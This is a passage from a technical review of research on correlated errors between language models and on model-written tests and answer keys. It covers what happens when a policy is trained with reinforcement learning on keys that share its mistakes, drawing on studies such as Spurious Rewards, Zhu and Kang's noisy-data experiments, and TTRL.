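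They also had a small model that had learned a task label examples for a larger model, which then trained on those labels, some of them wrong. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points from 75.1 percent, and it rose more when the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the models.

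Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. They checked this on test questions that the small model answered correctly but the larger model got wrong even after training on the true answers. When the larger model was trained on the small model's labels instead, it got 42.2 percent of these right. This suggests that a policy learns more from an answer key written by a model that makes different mistakes, but the experiment used supervised training on labels, so it doesn't measure the effect of shared errors under GRPO. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also making it worse.

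They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

### How much a panel of models adds

Developers often try to catch wrong keys by asking several models, and shared errors limit what they gain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. He then converted the average correlation φ̄ between two judges' errors into an effective number of votes:

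$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of φ̄ = 0.391 between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. The average of the nine judges' errors varies from item to item about as much as the average of two independent judges' errors would. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent.

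The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those verdicts were wrong. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02 percent. All nine actual judges were wrong on 51 items, and Kohli's counts imply that they gave the same wrong label on 29 of those.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and sampling at a higher temperature left the effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. This is a problem for pipelines that ask one model for an answer key under several prompts and keep the answers that agree. The results may partly reflect Kohli's deliberate inclusion of many pairs on which people disagree, but on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people gave the same label, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 votes.

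### Related models, hard questions and faulty keys

Models can fail on the same questions because the models are related, because some questions mislead nearly every model, or because the benchmark's answer key is wrong. Changing the author model can reduce only the first kind of error.

Using a different model reduces the overlap in errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions requiring a rough estimate of a quantity. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between two answers from different models. Repeated answers from one model to the same question behaved like independent draws, so the 0.91 comes from differences between questions, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

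It is less clear whether the other model should also come from another family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges that choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shops, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The table gives the average error correlation for same-family and different-family pairs.

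| Source | Models compared | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges of sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading commercial judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 vision-language models | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The large difference in *SynthAVE* may arise partly because some configurations differ only in their prompt. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), pairs from different families had a higher error correlation than pairs from the same family on cases that a committee should reject (0.60 against 0.48). The effect of family was statistically indistinguishable from zero after adjustment for the models' capability and the subject. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family effect either.

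Capability may explain much of the inconsistency. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated (0.60). In the Colombian data, models also clustered by accuracy instead of by vendor, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. In the data from Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

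Using a different model family to write the answer keys may therefore help less when both models are strong. If a developer has a rival's frontier model write the keys for its own frontier policy, the keys could still contain many of the policy's mistakes. The regression on Hugging Face data suggests that switching families removes more of the shared mistakes for small models built on the same base weights.

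Pairing a strong model with a weak one reduces the overlap more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the commercial judges and five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download). This is partly because their error rates differ. Two judges with error rates of 11 and 34 percent can't have a correlation above about 0.49, even if the worse judge makes every error the better one makes. But 0.07 is far below that limit. Adding the small models to the six commercial judges roughly doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority was right less often than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5 against 93.3 percent).

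The share of the remaining overlap attributed to hard questions depends on how difficulty is measured. Kohli measured it by how much people disagree and found that it explained 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. With finer categories, it explained 13 to 34 percent, depending on the dataset. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the small models' errors and found that adjusting for it barely changed the correlation among the commercial judges.

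Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used and got a very different result. They fitted an item response theory model, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. They then checked whether the language models still agreed more than ability and difficulty would predict. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than predicted.

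However, this method infers difficulty from the errors of the models being studied. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, even those closely related models no longer seemed correlated, because the method attributed their shared mistakes to item difficulty. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors. They conclude that one can't tell from the HELM data whether the models are independent or so similar that their similarity can't be detected.

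This dispute matters less for answer keys than it seems. Jo and colleagues estimated a difficulty for each answer option, not just for each question, so a wrong option that attracts most models counts as a difficult item. Such an option produces a shared misconception. If a model records it as the correct answer and the policy chooses it, the policy earns the reward whether or not the two models count as statistically independent. The dispute does affect the remedy, because having a different model write the key helps little on a question that misleads every available model.

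Faulty benchmark keys can make models look more alike in their mistakes than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an early study of 37 models on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. For six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When nearly all models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, evaluators should therefore check the key before counting the answer as a shared misconception. Bradley considered such questions exceptional, though, and a typical pair of models in his data still matched on wrong answers far more often than chance would predict.

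Faulty keys matter most for claims about questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 frontier models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions (3.3 percent), about 30 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the models' pairwise correlations. The gap remained with only one model per provider. But with only 16 such questions, a few wrong keys could account for much of that total. Among the ten hardest Colombian questions, Manrique and colleagues found one with contradictory figures in an answer option, one that was ambiguous, and two that depended on a document the models never received.

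In the estimation questions, by contrast, faulty answer keys explain little of the models' shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of the stored answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the shared error by only about 5 percent.

### What multiple choice leaves out

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice questions or from judges with two or three possible verdicts. These formats force some agreement. If judges can only accept or reject, any two that are both wrong must have given the same verdict. On a four-option question, a model that answers wrongly must pick one of three wrong options, which the question's writer has usually chosen to look plausible. A policy that writes its own number, proof or program has many more ways to be wrong.

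Models' errors stay correlated on open-answer questions, where there is no list of options. In the estimation questions, different models tended to be too high or too low on the same items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. But two errors in the same direction are rarely the same answer. For open answers, the leaderboard figures of 42 and 60 percent are therefore best read as evidence that many models converge on some wrong answers, not as estimates of the false positive rate in training.

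None of these studies compares a program written by one model with answers from another, which is the comparison that matters for a checker. The program and the answers could share fewer mistakes than two sets of answers do, because a model that tends to make errors in long calculations can write code to do them instead. If the model misread a rule, its program would contain the same misreading, as in the weekday example. However, Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programs with the same misconception can still fail on different inputs.

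## Tests written by the model that wrote the program

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with an expected value. A set of tests is a checker if a program earns a reward of 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise. Software engineering researchers have often had one model write both a program and its tests. Their experiments are closer than leaderboard data to the case where a model's checker grades a related policy's answers.

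### Two ways to share a mistake

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example of a wrong program and a wrong test that agree. The program is `StringUtils.equals`, a Java method that should return true when two pieces of text have the same contents, even if they are stored in different types of object, such as `String` and `StringBuilder`. The faulty version uses the comparison built into `String`, which returns true only if the other object is also a `String`. It therefore returns false when it compares "abc" stored as a `String` with "abc" stored as a `StringBuilder`.

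When Zhao and colleagues showed a model this faulty code and asked for tests, the model wrote one with false as the expected result for that same pair. The faulty method passes this test and the corrected method fails it, so using the test as a checker would reward the bug.

The bug comes from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects, not from the model. The model's tests correctly expected true when it first wrote a description of what the method should do and then wrote the tests from that description, without the code.

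A test writer can share an error with a program because it has read the program (shared context) or because it would make the same mistake without reading it. The second cause is shared weights if one model wrote both the program and the tests, or the looser link of shared training if two related models wrote them.

In reinforcement learning, the author model normally writes a checker before the policy has answered anything, so it can't copy a mistake from the policy's response. If the two agree on a wrong answer, they reached it separately. Shared context matters earlier, when a pipeline accepts a task because a reference solution passes the checker. If DeepSeek's synthesis agent, for example, writes the checker with a faulty solution in its context, the checker may repeat the fault.

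### Tests that follow faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the harm from shared context. They used five models and three sets of Python tasks: HumanEval+ with 164 problems, MBPP with 974 introductory ones, and BigCodeBench with 1,140 harder tasks that often need external libraries. Each model wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers kept programs that gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's own tests and dropped those that crashed.

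They then removed the easy cases. They discarded any program that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and if several remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest. So the faults in the experiment show up on relatively few inputs.

Next, the models wrote tests for these programs. In the test-driven workflow, the model started a new session and saw only the task description. In the agentic workflow, the session already contained the request for a program and the faulty program as the model's reply, and the next message asked for unit tests. This imitates a user who asks a coding assistant to write something and then to test it. In other conditions, the model started a new session and saw the faulty program, with or without the task description. The models could revise tests that didn't compile, but got no other feedback.

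A test counted as detecting a fault only if the faulty program failed it and the benchmark's reference solution passed it. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25 percent. The table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate fell below the rate for its own tests written from the description alone.

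| Model | Description and code in one prompt | Code earlier in the conversation | Chain-of-thought prompt with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 |

All fifteen differences are statistically significant. With chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests, four models lost about as much as with a plain prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini lost more. Asking the model to summarize the code first, or to question its own tests afterwards, didn't remove the loss either.

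When the prompt included the faulty code, the task description made little difference. Tests written from both scored 1.9 points higher on average than tests written from the code alone. On MBPP, tests written from deliberately vague descriptions alone detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description plus the code.

The likely reason is that the models copied expected outputs from the code. Tests written from the description alone did not outnumber the other tests, and they did not consistently run more lines of the program. In many cases they were also less likely than the other tests to reach an input on which the faulty program and the reference solution differ. Yet they detected more faults, so they must have had the right expected output more often when they did reach such an input. Konstantinou and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because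 they did not check the expected outputs directly.

### What the other 75 percent could be

In this design the same model writes the tests with and without the code, so the difference of about 11 points is an effect of context. Any effect of the model's weights is present in both arms and cancels out. No arm has a different model write the tests, and Konstantinou and colleagues say that workflows with several independent models might behave differently.

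It would therefore be a mistake to read the 75 percent of faults that went undetected even without the code as shared misconceptions. A test set can miss a fault in at least three ways:

- None of its inputs makes the faulty program go wrong.
- An input does, but the expected output is the same wrong value, so the program passes. This is the shared misconception.
- An input does, but the expected output is some other wrong value, so the faulty program and the reference solution both fail.

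The first two would produce false positives in training, but the third would not, because the wrong program gets no reward. Correct programs get none either. So the share of false positives is unknown, and the share due to misconceptions is smaller still.

The paper also does not specify whether each task had one faulty program per model or one shared by all five. If all five shared one, most models were testing another model's mistake, and the result has even less to do with their own misconceptions.

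The researchers chose faults that few inputs expose, which probably also explains much of why the figure was only 25 percent. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with eleven older models, but with a wrong program picked at random for each task. Tests written from the description alone caught 69 percent of these programs, averaged over three benchmarks, even though the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

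In the data from Huang and colleagues, detection fell to 63 percent when the model was given both the description and the wrong program, and to 42 percent when it was given only the wrong program. The description thus prevented most of the drop, whereas in the newer experiment it prevented almost none. Perhaps a description helps a model notice a gross error in the code but not a subtle one.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common shared errors are when a model's own checks fail. It had agents write engineering simulations and check them, then classified why the checks missed wrong results. In 71 failed submissions (28.5 percent), the program and the reference calculation shared an unvalidated assumption or error. Other checks failed for unrelated reasons. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a tolerance larger than the displacement it was supposed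 to find, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The agents wrote code and checks in one session, so the 28.5 percent mixes both routes. The figure also depends on how the researchers drew their categories, and one submission could fall into several.

### Whether models trust their own code more

Huang and colleagues concluded that models writing tests are less susceptible to errors in their own code than to errors in code from elsewhere, although one might expect the reverse if a model's code and tests share the same misconceptions. For each model, they took the share of its tests that were correct when it was shown a correct program and subtracted the share that were correct when it was shown a wrong one. This gap averaged 17.1 points for programs from elsewhere and 8.5 points for programs the model had written.

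The individual results support this less clearly than the averages do. The gap was smaller for a model's own code in 21 of 33 combinations of model and benchmark. On HumanEval, Llama 3 had a gap of 76.2 points with other code and 31.4 with its own, and without it the average gap on that benchmark would be slightly larger for own code (5.3 against 3.9 points). On MBPP, CodeLlama had a gap of −27.8 points with its own code, which is hard to interpret as a measure of being misled, because its tests were far more accurate when it had seen its wrong programs than when it had seen its correct ones. The median gap over all 33 combinations is 13.1 points for own code and 16.8 for other code, a much smaller difference than the one between the averages.

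Even if this result were solid, it would not show that models lack shared misconceptions. The test writer saw a program in every condition, so the comparison measures how far models trust code they are shown. It may also leave out the most important cases, the tasks on which a model always makes the same mistake. Huang and colleagues say they compared identical tasks, and if that means each model had to produce both a correct and a wrong program for the same task, those cases dropped out. The result implies only that giving a faulty program to a different model for testing is probably no safer than giving it back to the model that wrote it, as long as the tester can read the program.

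Huang and colleagues also tried to measure how often tests confirm a program's wrong behavior. Of the tests written from wrong code alone, 34.8 percent passed when run on that code, compared with 26.3 percent of tests written from correct code. Zhao and colleagues object that a buggy program usually behaves correctly on most inputs, so most tests that pass on it would also pass on the fixed version. They count a test as misguided only if the buggy version passes and the fixed version fails. By this stricter measure, showing models buggy code still significantly increased the number of misguided tests across 11 models and 318 Java methods.

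### Mistakes that recur without the code

*Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA, 2026) comes closer to the situation in training, where the checker's author has never seen the response. Four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. The suites then ran against a correct human-written program and against wrong implementations of the same request, on projects where the model that wrote the tests had itself produced a wrong implementation. The last column converts the two rates into Youden's index J.

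| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong programs that failed | Suites that passed the correct program | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 83.5% | 42.2% | 0.26 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 35.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 50.8% | 30.1% | −0.19 |
| Fable 5 | 13.0% | 55.9% | −0.31 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote the test suites that most often passed the correct program, but those suites caught very few wrong programs. Their J is negative, so a policy rewarded by such tests would learn to prefer the wrong programs. One would expect this pattern from shared misconceptions, and the model had no faulty code to copy.

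The evidence is thin, however. The figure for Fable 5 comes from seven projects, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 28.9 percent, and the figure for GPT-5.6 comes from ten projects, with an interval from 23 to 78 percent. The rates for correct programs come from a different, larger set of projects, so J is only indicative. A suite can also reject a correct program because it depends on a detail that the specification leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. The model's own programs would tend to handle that detail the way the tests expect, whether or not the programs were correct. This is more a shared habit than a misconception, but a policy would still learn it. Each model's tests were apparently run only on related programs, so it is unknown whether another model's tests would have caught more.

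### Wrong expected outputs and missing inputs

A misconception usually enters a test through the expected output. Huang and colleagues sorted GPT-4's incorrect tests on HumanEval by type of error. When the model had seen only the task description, 99.3 percent of these tests had a wrong expected output and 0.7 percent had an invalid input.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) compared how models' programs scored on tests the models wrote and on the benchmark's real tests. When a model wrote random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, its programs scored up to 5 percent higher than on the real tests. When the model wrote the outputs too, its programs scored up to 40 percent higher. On some problems that a model failed entirely, its program passed all of the model's own tests. Both figures are maxima, and the inputs also differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the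 inflation comes from the model-written outputs.

Model-written tests can be very good when the model doesn't have to supply the expected outputs. In *Automating Autograding*, Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024) gave GPT-4 the text and the instructor's solution for 26 beginner C problems from a programming course. GPT-4 wrote the test inputs, and the instructor's solution produced the expected outputs. Of 8,595 invalid student programs, 23 passed these tests, while 1,260 passed the instructor's own. For example, 789 programs that should have reversed a number's digits failed on inputs such as 0 and 1000, which the instructor had not thought to try.

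At first, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the expected outputs as well. It got some of them wrong, even after confirming that it had obtained them by running the instructor's solution.

The tests still rejected 7.2 percent of the valid programs, nearly all of them on two problems. On one, GPT-4 tested a negative starting index and one larger than the ending index, although the problem text rules out both. A trusted solution therefore doesn't protect against a misreading of which inputs are allowed. The figure of 23 is a minimum, because the researchers reviewed only programs on which the two sets of tests disagreed, and would not have noticed an error that both sets missed. Most importantly, students wrote the programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model's tests would catch errors that come from its own misconceptions.

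Tests with correct expected outputs can still miss wrong programs if they lack the right inputs, and a better test writer doesn't always help. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) used generated tests to choose among up to 500 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the tests with a 32-billion-parameter one improved the accuracy of the chosen programs by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+. The main problem seemed to be that the tests didn't check behaviours that distinguish wrong programs from correct ones.

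### Having a different model write the tests

Two experiments from 2026 vary both the context and the model. In the preregistered study *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three services that keep data between requests. A verifier that worked from the specification in a fresh context detected significantly more of the faults than the builder's own tests. A verifier from another provider did not detect more than the fresh-context verifier.

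This design separates context from model more cleanly than the earlier ones, and context again made the difference. But the researchers planted all 46 mistakes in programs that the builder had written correctly, so the mistakes didn't come from a misconception that the verifier could share. The experiment shows that builders test too little of their own work and that a fresh look at the specification helps, but it doesn't show whether a different model would be better at catching mistakes the builder actually makes.

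Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied mistakes that models themselves made when repairing programs after an upgrade of the language or database they run on. Some upgrades change results without raising an error, so that a program prints 3, for example, where it used to print `Priority.HIGH`. Before repairing a program, each of four models wrote test inputs for it. Tests written by the model that made the repair let through no more wrong repairs than tests written by the other models. The test writer's capability seemed to matter more, as the strongest of the four wrote the best tests for all the models' repairs.

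This is the most direct comparison of same-model and cross-model tests so far, and it gives some reason to doubt that related models miss the same inputs. But the analysis covers only 21 tasks, the researchers added it after seeing the data, and the repairs were choices from a menu of code fragments. More importantly, the models wrote only the inputs, and the expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version of the language. A model that misunderstood what the program should do could therefore still write a good test if it picked a revealing input. Wrong expected outputs are probably the main way a misconception gets into a checker, so the experiment leaves out the part that matters most for training.

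Measuring that part would require at least two models that each write programs and, in separate sessions, write complete tests from the description alone. Simply comparing detection rates isn't enough, because stronger models will write better tests for every model's programs. A shared misconception would be indicated if each model's tests were worse at catching its own wrong programs than the tests' general quality and the difficulty of exposing the faults would predict.

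## Training on wrong answer keys drawn from the policy's own mistakes

The most direct way to test how a shared misconception affects training is to train a policy with its own wrong answers as keys. Researchers have done this with mathematics problems for which they also had the correct answers, so they could measure how much harm the wrong keys did.

### Wrong keys that seemed to work

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each training problem 64 times and recorded its most common answer. They kept the problems on which that answer was wrong and used GRPO to train the same model to match it. Because each key was the model's most common answer, no other wrong key could have matched more of its responses.

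They also trained the model with other rewards. The model initially scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. The table shows how many points each reward added in 300 training steps.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's majority answer, whether correct or wrong | 27.1 |
| Matching the majority answer, only on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
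| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong keys helped almost as much as the correct ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they reinforce misconceptions. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why they helped. Many wrong answers are close to the correct one, so the key rewards reasoning that is mostly sound. And a response can only match a key if it ends in a readable answer, so the policy learns to finish its work and present a result even when the key is wrong.

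Training on wrong keys also led the model to reason in Python code more often. The share of responses containing code rose from 65 percent to about 90 percent, although the model had no way to run the code. Before training, the model was right 60.9 percent of the time when it wrote code and 28.0 percent of the time when it didn't. But the increase in code can't fully explain the gain in accuracy. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from responses that contained code, training on wrong keys still produced the full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on harder tests.

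The gains mostly disappeared outside the Qwen models. Llama models improved little or got worse, and OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct keys. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct keys clearly worked better than any alternative on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose problems were newer than the model's training data.

This last result points to memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the older test problems were in Qwen's training data. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Rewarding the model for matching its own wrong majority answers failed there, which is fairly direct evidence against the idea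 that such keys are harmless. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that retrieve memorized answers. But it counts every question the model gets right only after training as leaked, so it can't show how much of the gain came from memory.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a different objection, that *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers understated how well the untrained models perform. A result from Shao and colleagues supports this. When they made the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose 15 points, from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. Training on wrong keys raised it by 24.1 points.

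Papers also disagree about clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a response. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when rewards carry no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees, arguing, in Gupta and Joshi's summary, that the effect is too small and that stronger models from other families also gain. This dispute is mainly about coin-flip rewards. For wrong keys, it matters more that a gain over the untrained model is weak evidence of what the keys taught. Comparing wrong keys with correct keys and with a reward for format alone is more informative.

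### Removing the keys that were correct after all

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang made these comparisons with the keys from *Spurious Rewards*. Before training, they read 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the program that compared answers failed to recognize the same answer written in a different form.

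Zhu and Kang therefore had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic mathematics program compared the keys with these lists, and GPT-5 judged the keys it had not matched. They checked samples of 100 by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions when they found mistakes, until a new sample contained none. They removed 16.4 percent of the keys and kept 12,769 problems.

If GPT-5 Pro lists an invalid answer, the method at worst drops a wrong key from the dataset, but if it misses a valid answer, a correct key can stay in. Some correct keys may have stayed in, because a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more of them only about once in a hundred times if the true share were 16.4 percent. In that case, the experiment understates the harm from wrong keys.

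### What the wrong keys cost

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems for three passes through the data, or about 600 steps. Accuracy was lower after training on wrong keys than on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. The tests included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after the model's last update. Rewarding format alone worked at least as well as training on the wrong keys, and up to 5.6 points better. So the policy apparently learned nothing useful from the wrong keys beyond how to present an answer.

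The damage is easier to see when the model gets several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Averaged over the tests, the model trained on wrong keys had a higher pass@k than the untrained model only at k = 1. With more attempts it fell behind by up to 6.1 points, whereas training on correct keys improved pass@k at every k.

One would expect this pattern if training drives out answers that the policy gives only occasionally. Suppose a policy gives a tempting wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the correct answer 10 percent of the time. At least one of 16 attempts will be correct 81 percent of the time. If training makes the policy give the wrong answer every time, pass@1 on this question falls by only 10 points, but pass@16 falls by 81. An evaluation that samples one answer per question could easily miss this loss, especially if better presentation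 raises the score on other questions.

Zhu and Kang also mixed correct and wrong keys in different proportions. The average loss over five tests was 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and rose steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were. They found no threshold below which wrong keys were harmless. However, 1.5 points is a modest loss when a tenth of the keys are wrong in the way that best fits the policy's own errors.

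Responses became shorter as the share of wrong keys rose. On AIME, the average fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning, but length alone is doubtful evidence because responses can also get shorter when a model improves. In *TTRL*, a majority-vote experiment discussed below, a smaller Qwen model's responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems became 73 percent shorter while its accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent.

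Zhu and Kang conclude that earlier experiments found little harm because some of their supposedly wrong keys were correct. But their figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. If the drop in score grows linearly between 10 and 100 percent wrong keys, a dataset with 84 percent wrong keys should lower the score by about 8.3 points, so removing the correct keys would add only about 1.5 points to the drop. But the gap on MATH-500 grew by about 4 points, from 5 in *Spurious Rewards* to 9.

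Training length may explain some of the remaining difference between the two sets of results. Shao and colleagues report figures for 300 training steps, half as many as Zhu and Kang used. In the longer experiment, the model trained on wrong keys performed best at around step 200 and then declined, while the model trained on correct keys kept improving until about step 600. Wrong keys may do little visible harm while the policy is still learning to present its answers, and more once it stops gaining from that.

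Changing the algorithm didn't help much. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO, and none beat the original by more than 2 points on every test. One variant used the correction for noisy rewards proposed by Cai and colleagues, which failed even when given the true share of wrong keys. The correction assumes that errors are random, but a wrong key produces systematic errors.

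### Whether the shared mistake causes the harm

Zhu and Kang attribute the loss to a "confirmation bias loop", in which the policy earns rewards for answers it already prefers, becomes more confident in them, and stops exploring alternatives. As evidence, they report that the average reward during training was 149 percent higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, and that the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, was 9 percent lower on average.

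Both measurements compare a run with only wrong keys to a run with only correct keys. The difference in reward follows almost directly from how the datasets were made. The wrong keys are the model's most common answers, so it matches them often from the start. The correct keys probably belonged to the same problems, which the model usually gets wrong, so it would rarely match them at first. The reward measurement is still a useful warning, because a developer who watched only the reward would prefer the run that produced the worse model.

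The lower entropy fits the proposed loop, but entropy would also fall if the policy learned to repeat its most common answers and they happened to be correct. So the two measurements show that own-error keys are easy for the policy to match, but they don't show that this ease lowers accuracy on new problems.

Gupta and Joshi place these keys among the errors that a policy can't exploit, presumably because no single trick earns the reward on every question. That classification is easy to misread, because the policy doesn't need a trick to earn the reward if the keys already contain its usual answers.

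The arm with random keys is a bigger problem for the simple account of shared errors. Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random ones, such as whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. The policy should almost never match such keys, so they should leave it unchanged. Instead, its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though Zhu and Kang stopped this run after two passes because pilot runs had collapsed. (These random keys are different from the coin-flip rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, which rewarded about half of all responses whatever they said.)

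Part of the likely explanation is that own-error keys, unlike random keys, reward responses that end in a readable answer and often contain mostly sound reasoning. A response matches a random number only by accident, so random keys don't reward sound reasoning. The benefits of own-error keys can hide the harm from their wrong answers.

Accidental matches may also do damage. Each training step used 64 problems with 16 responses each, or 1,024 responses. If they all ended in a whole number between 1 and 1,000, about one per step would match its random key. GRPO gives a response an advantage of about +3.9 if it is the only match in its group, while groups without a match contribute nothing to the update. Widely used optimizers such as Adam rescale updates, so a weak signal can move the model's parameters about as far as a strong one. Over hundreds of steps, these updates could push the policy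 towards whatever unusual responses happened to match. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, unmatched wrong keys should do much less harm in a dataset where most keys are correct, because the correct keys would dominate each update.

The comparison with random keys therefore can't show whether it matters that the policy shares the key's mistake. Zhu and Kang did not include the arm needed to test this, which would use equally many wrong keys for the same problems, written by a model from another family. Those keys would also be readable and often nearly correct, but they would match fewer of the policy's own wrong answers. If they did less harm than own-error keys, the difference could be attributed to the shared mistakes.

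Zhu and Kang's experiment with database queries shows that wrong keys can hurt even when the policy had no part in writing them. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into the query language SQL, and found errors in 62 percent of the answers. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected version. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The questions are often ambiguous, so the models may misread some of them in the same way as the people who wrote the answers, but Zhu and Kang did not measure how often this happened.

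### The policy's majority vote as the key

Test-time reinforcement learning generates a new key from the policy's own responses at every step instead of using a stored one. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses to each question and used the most common answer as the key. They then trained the policy with GRPO on 32 of the responses, rewarding those that matched the key. The procedure uses no ground-truth answers, and the key changes whenever the policy's most common answer does.

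Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. On AMC, a smaller Qwen model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. If training on each question affected only that question, the policy could only have learned to repeat its initial majority answers, and could not have exceeded their accuracy. Learning on some questions evidently helped it on others, as one would expect from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

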